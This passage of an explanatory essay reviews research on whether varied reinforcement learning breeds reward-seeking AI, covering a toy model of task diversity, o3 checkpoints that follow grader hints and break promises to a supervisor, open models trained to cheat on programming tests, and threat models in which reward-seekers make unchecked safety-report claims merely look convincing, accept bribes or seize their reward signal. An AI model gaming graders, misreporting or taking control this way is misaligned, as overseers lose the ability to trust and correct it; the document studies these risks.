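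As an invented example, suppose the transfer is 0.5 for both the habit and the skill of reward-seeking, and 0.05 for local skills. With 21 tasks, each task benefits from its own practice and from practice on the 20 others. Reward-seeking therefore develops 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 11 times as fast as with one task, while local skills develop only 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2 times as fast.

| Number of tasks | Speed-up for reward-seeking | Speed-up for local skills | Ratio |
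|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 21 | 11 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 101 | 51 | 6 | 8.5 |

*Physics of RL* calls the smallest number of tasks at which reward-seeking wins the *critical diversity*. The critical diversity is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. When local skills barely transfer, this relationship is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

This follows from the equations. While p is small, a habit that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to become common, because training has fewer examples of it to reinforce. If local skills don't transfer, they take the same time to catch up however many tasks there are. The rarer habit can still win, but only if extra tasks speed it up about ten times as much.

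In the illustration, where local skills transfer a little, the ratio in the last column never exceeds 10, so a habit that starts out rare enough would lose no matter how many tasks the developers added. The prediction that variety will eventually produce a reward-seeker therefore depends heavily on how little local skills transfer, which nobody in this debate has measured.

The post also simulates tasks that differ in their starting points and in how similar they are. Reward-seeking still becomes more common as training becomes more varied, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills.

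### Objections to the toy model

*Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. It assumes that every attempt either is reward-seeking or isn't, that transfers add up, and that getting better at a task one way doesn't help with doing it the other way. But a real AI that thinks about what a grader wants still needs the skill to write the program. The post suggests that a better model would let reward-seeking attempts benefit from local skills, which would make it easier for reward-seeking to win.

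One commenter pointed out that skills should use resources. If a single general skill replaced hundreds of local ones, training might produce it even if it started out very rare. But if reward-seeking worked only because the AI had already learned each local skill, it would use extra resources for little benefit, and training shouldn't favour it. The commenter also noted that generality doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from other abilities, since arithmetic also helps with many tasks.

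Another commenter thought that reasoning about reward might help an AI discover good strategies and apply lessons from one task to another, but that narrower drives could do this better. For example, an AI that has a drive to find errors in programs may notice more of them than one that keeps considering what the grader will check.

The outcome may also depend on what the AI tries first. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which early strategies get more practice and so improve further. According to the influential essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, reward generally shapes an AI's habits without becoming what the AI pursues. The equations also allow this, because an AI that never thinks about reward has p = 0, so the share never grows, but the AI can still learn to score perfectly.

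### Signs of reward-seeking in trained models

*Physics of RL* was partly a response to observations of real models. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a paper on training models not to scheme. Its appendix includes cases in which a model had begun to reason about reward without being prompted to. The examples examined most closely in later work come from checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 that had gone through reinforcement learning for abilities but no safety training.

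*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tested such checkpoints with a simple conflict. The instructions asked for one kind of number, odd or even, while a stray block of data hinted that the other kind would earn reward. A late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early one. It sometimes followed it even when the prompt said that this would be misaligned or that a human would review its reasoning. It also decoded a hint written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. It didn't follow the hint when the data described the number as a cost or a loss, so it wasn't simply responding to anything that stood out.

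A model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed models' beliefs and observed their behavior. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, which implied that graders prefer one way of writing a program and users another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies write programs the way they think graders prefer, the model is favoring graders over users. The reverse is true if both write them the way they think users prefer.

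Across four checkpoints, o3 sided more and more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of programming tasks and mixed on the other two. When the conflict didn't involve a grader, o3's preferences changed much less.

The researchers also created tasks where the grader's standards for honesty conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task.

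| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader preferred finished tasks | Broke its promise when the grader preferred honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint could look either very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority, and it usually identified the right one. But the o3 results come from a single training run, in which reinforcement learning went on for longer but nobody separately varied the number of tasks. The results show that reward-seeking can increase during training, but not that task variety causes the increase.

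### A closer look at variety

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) came closer to testing whether variety causes reward-seeking. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on programming tasks with many different scoring flaws. Earlier studies used only a few flaws, which a model could exploit by memorizing a trick. Yudelson and Ivanov wanted the models to learn something broader.

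Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. They also cheated more than the original models on some tasks they hadn't trained on. But they often tried one trick and gave up if it failed. In a maze task, the model could have found the file that calculated its reward and seen how to exploit it. It rarely looked, but when it did, it exploited the reward calculation. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a broad set of tricks and a slight inclination to use them. They argue that a general drive for reward should have produced similar gains wherever there was a score to exploit.

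The result is closer to a kludge than to a single aim. Contrary to the toy model's prediction, Yudelson and Ivanov consider that a model that cheats in one or two ways might come to treat cheating as part of its character, whereas a model that encounters many flaws could learn a separate trick for each. They admit that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results. The models may also have trained too briefly, and a small penalty for long answers may have discouraged them from exploring.

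Højmark and colleagues reached a different conclusion about two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, starting from the same two open models. Changing GPT-OSS's beliefs about the grader shifted its choice of programming style by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after it. For Kimi, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents used to change these beliefs never mentioned the tricks that the models had learned, so Højmark and colleagues infer a broad tendency to satisfy graders. But these figures come from short programming tasks, which resemble the training. A tendency to satisfy graders could strongly affect a model's behavior when it writes programs and have little effect elsewhere, which would fit both studies.

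Neither study compared copies of one model that had the same total amount of training but different numbers of task types, such as 5, 20 and 100. *Physics of RL* proposes similar experiments that would also measure how well reward-seeking and local skills transfer. Almost all of Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks involved software, so they had varied flaws but little variety in the kind of work, and a good test would need variety in both.

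A single aim also requires the model to treat its many graders as one sort of thing. Bronson Schoen, who works on scheming at Apollo Research, accepts that training doesn't always have a single grader, even conceptually. But enough tasks do have one that models reason about a literal grader and look for it. They also seem to reason about which graders a given type of task is likely to have. If so, a model could have one aim, "satisfy whatever is grading this", while its idea of the grader changes from task to task.

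### What human evolution lacked

Our ancestors also faced plenty of variety, but humans didn't become fitness-seekers. This isn't strong evidence against the idea that variety favours a single aim, because the toy model's other conditions were mostly missing.

In the model, training can only reinforce a habit that already occurs. Nobody could reason about inclusive fitness before the concept existed, so p was zero, and no amount of variety could have raised it. By contrast, a language model is trained on text about graders, rewards and tests before its reinforcement learning begins.

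People could think about grandchildren, but they knew too little for such thinking to work better than their built-in drives in most decisions, so the skill gap was probably small or negative. A model that writes programs can sometimes read the tests and can often guess what they will check.

Genetic fitness was also a hard goal to learn. People have few children to learn from, wait decades for grandchildren, and can't genetically pass on what they learn. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model gets a score for each of many attempts, and later training builds on what worked.

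Evolution met only the transfer condition, because thinking about descendants could have been relevant to food, mates and rivals. But transfer can't help a habit that doesn't occur or that makes decisions worse. Under the toy model, therefore, humans wouldn't become fitness-seekers, but an AI might. The human case gives little evidence about an AI that already knows what a grader is and can benefit from thinking about it.

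Some of these conditions may be changing for humans. Where contraception is common, a strong wish for many children makes a much larger difference to how many a person has. If the wish is partly heritable and contraception remains common, selection should favour it. Only a few generations have had modern contraception, so most of any such effect would be still to come.

### Wanting the score without wanting what it was for

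A model that had become a pure reward-seeker would contradict the conclusion of the natural selection argument, because it would have internalized something close to its computed objective and would keep pursuing it in new situations. Training on more than one objective could have helped produce such a model, since no narrower aim would have been rewarded on every task.

Reward-seeking would still be only close to the computed objective, because "reward" can mean several things that coincide during training. A model's goal could be the number that training uses, the copy of that number in a log file, or a grader's approval. If the model later got access to the log file, it would have to choose between changing the log and doing the task. Training might never have distinguished between these goals, so even among reward-seeking goals, several can earn the same score.

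Reward-seeking behaviour doesn't establish that a model wants reward for its own sake either. A schemer also does what the grader rewards, but for a different reason, and has not internalized the computed objective. Commenters on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagreed about which description fits the late checkpoint of o3. One thought a schemer would be unlikely to reveal itself for a trivial reward, so the model was probably close to a simple reward-seeker. Another answered that the model had little reason to fear exposure, since developers rarely abandon or heavily retrain a model over something so small. A schemer might also seek reward out of habit, because doing so had always worked.

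Even an AI that does seek reward can be misaligned with the intended objective. A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagines an AI health coach that earns reward for a formula based on its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. It might suggest good exercise routines, as its developers intended, but it might also force the user to exercise without end, or seize control of the reward signal and ignore the user's health. The post's author agreed that a reward-seeker need not behave badly. In a new situation, it might do what a good grader would reward.

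Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that fitness-seekers are safer than schemers in several respects. Many of them seek something that people can easily give them, such as a high score. They may not cooperate with one another, because each is focused on its own task, and one copy would report another for a reward. Developers are also likely to notice their misbehaviour at first, since a reward-seeker has no reason to wait for a better opportunity.

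The same essay describes how reward-seekers could still contribute to a catastrophe. They try to do well only where someone might check. If a reward-seeker writes a safety report with a hundred claims and reviewers can verify sixty, it has a reason to get those sixty right and to make the other forty look convincing. Developers who relied on such reports could feel confident about an unsafe system.

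Because little is needed to satisfy fitness-seekers, other AIs or people who wanted power could easily bribe them. The fitness-seekers' aims might also change during use if one copy adopted an ambitious goal and passed it on to others through a shared memory.

A sufficiently capable fitness-seeker could be dangerous even if its aims stayed the same. People who control its score can lower it, so an AI able to take that control from them might see doing so as the surest way to protect even a modest reward. But an AI that cares only about its current task would have to take control before that task ends, so the risk depends partly on how long it thinks the task lasts. A reward-seeker that treats each answer as a separate task has little time for a takeover, while one that treats months of work as a single task could have enough.
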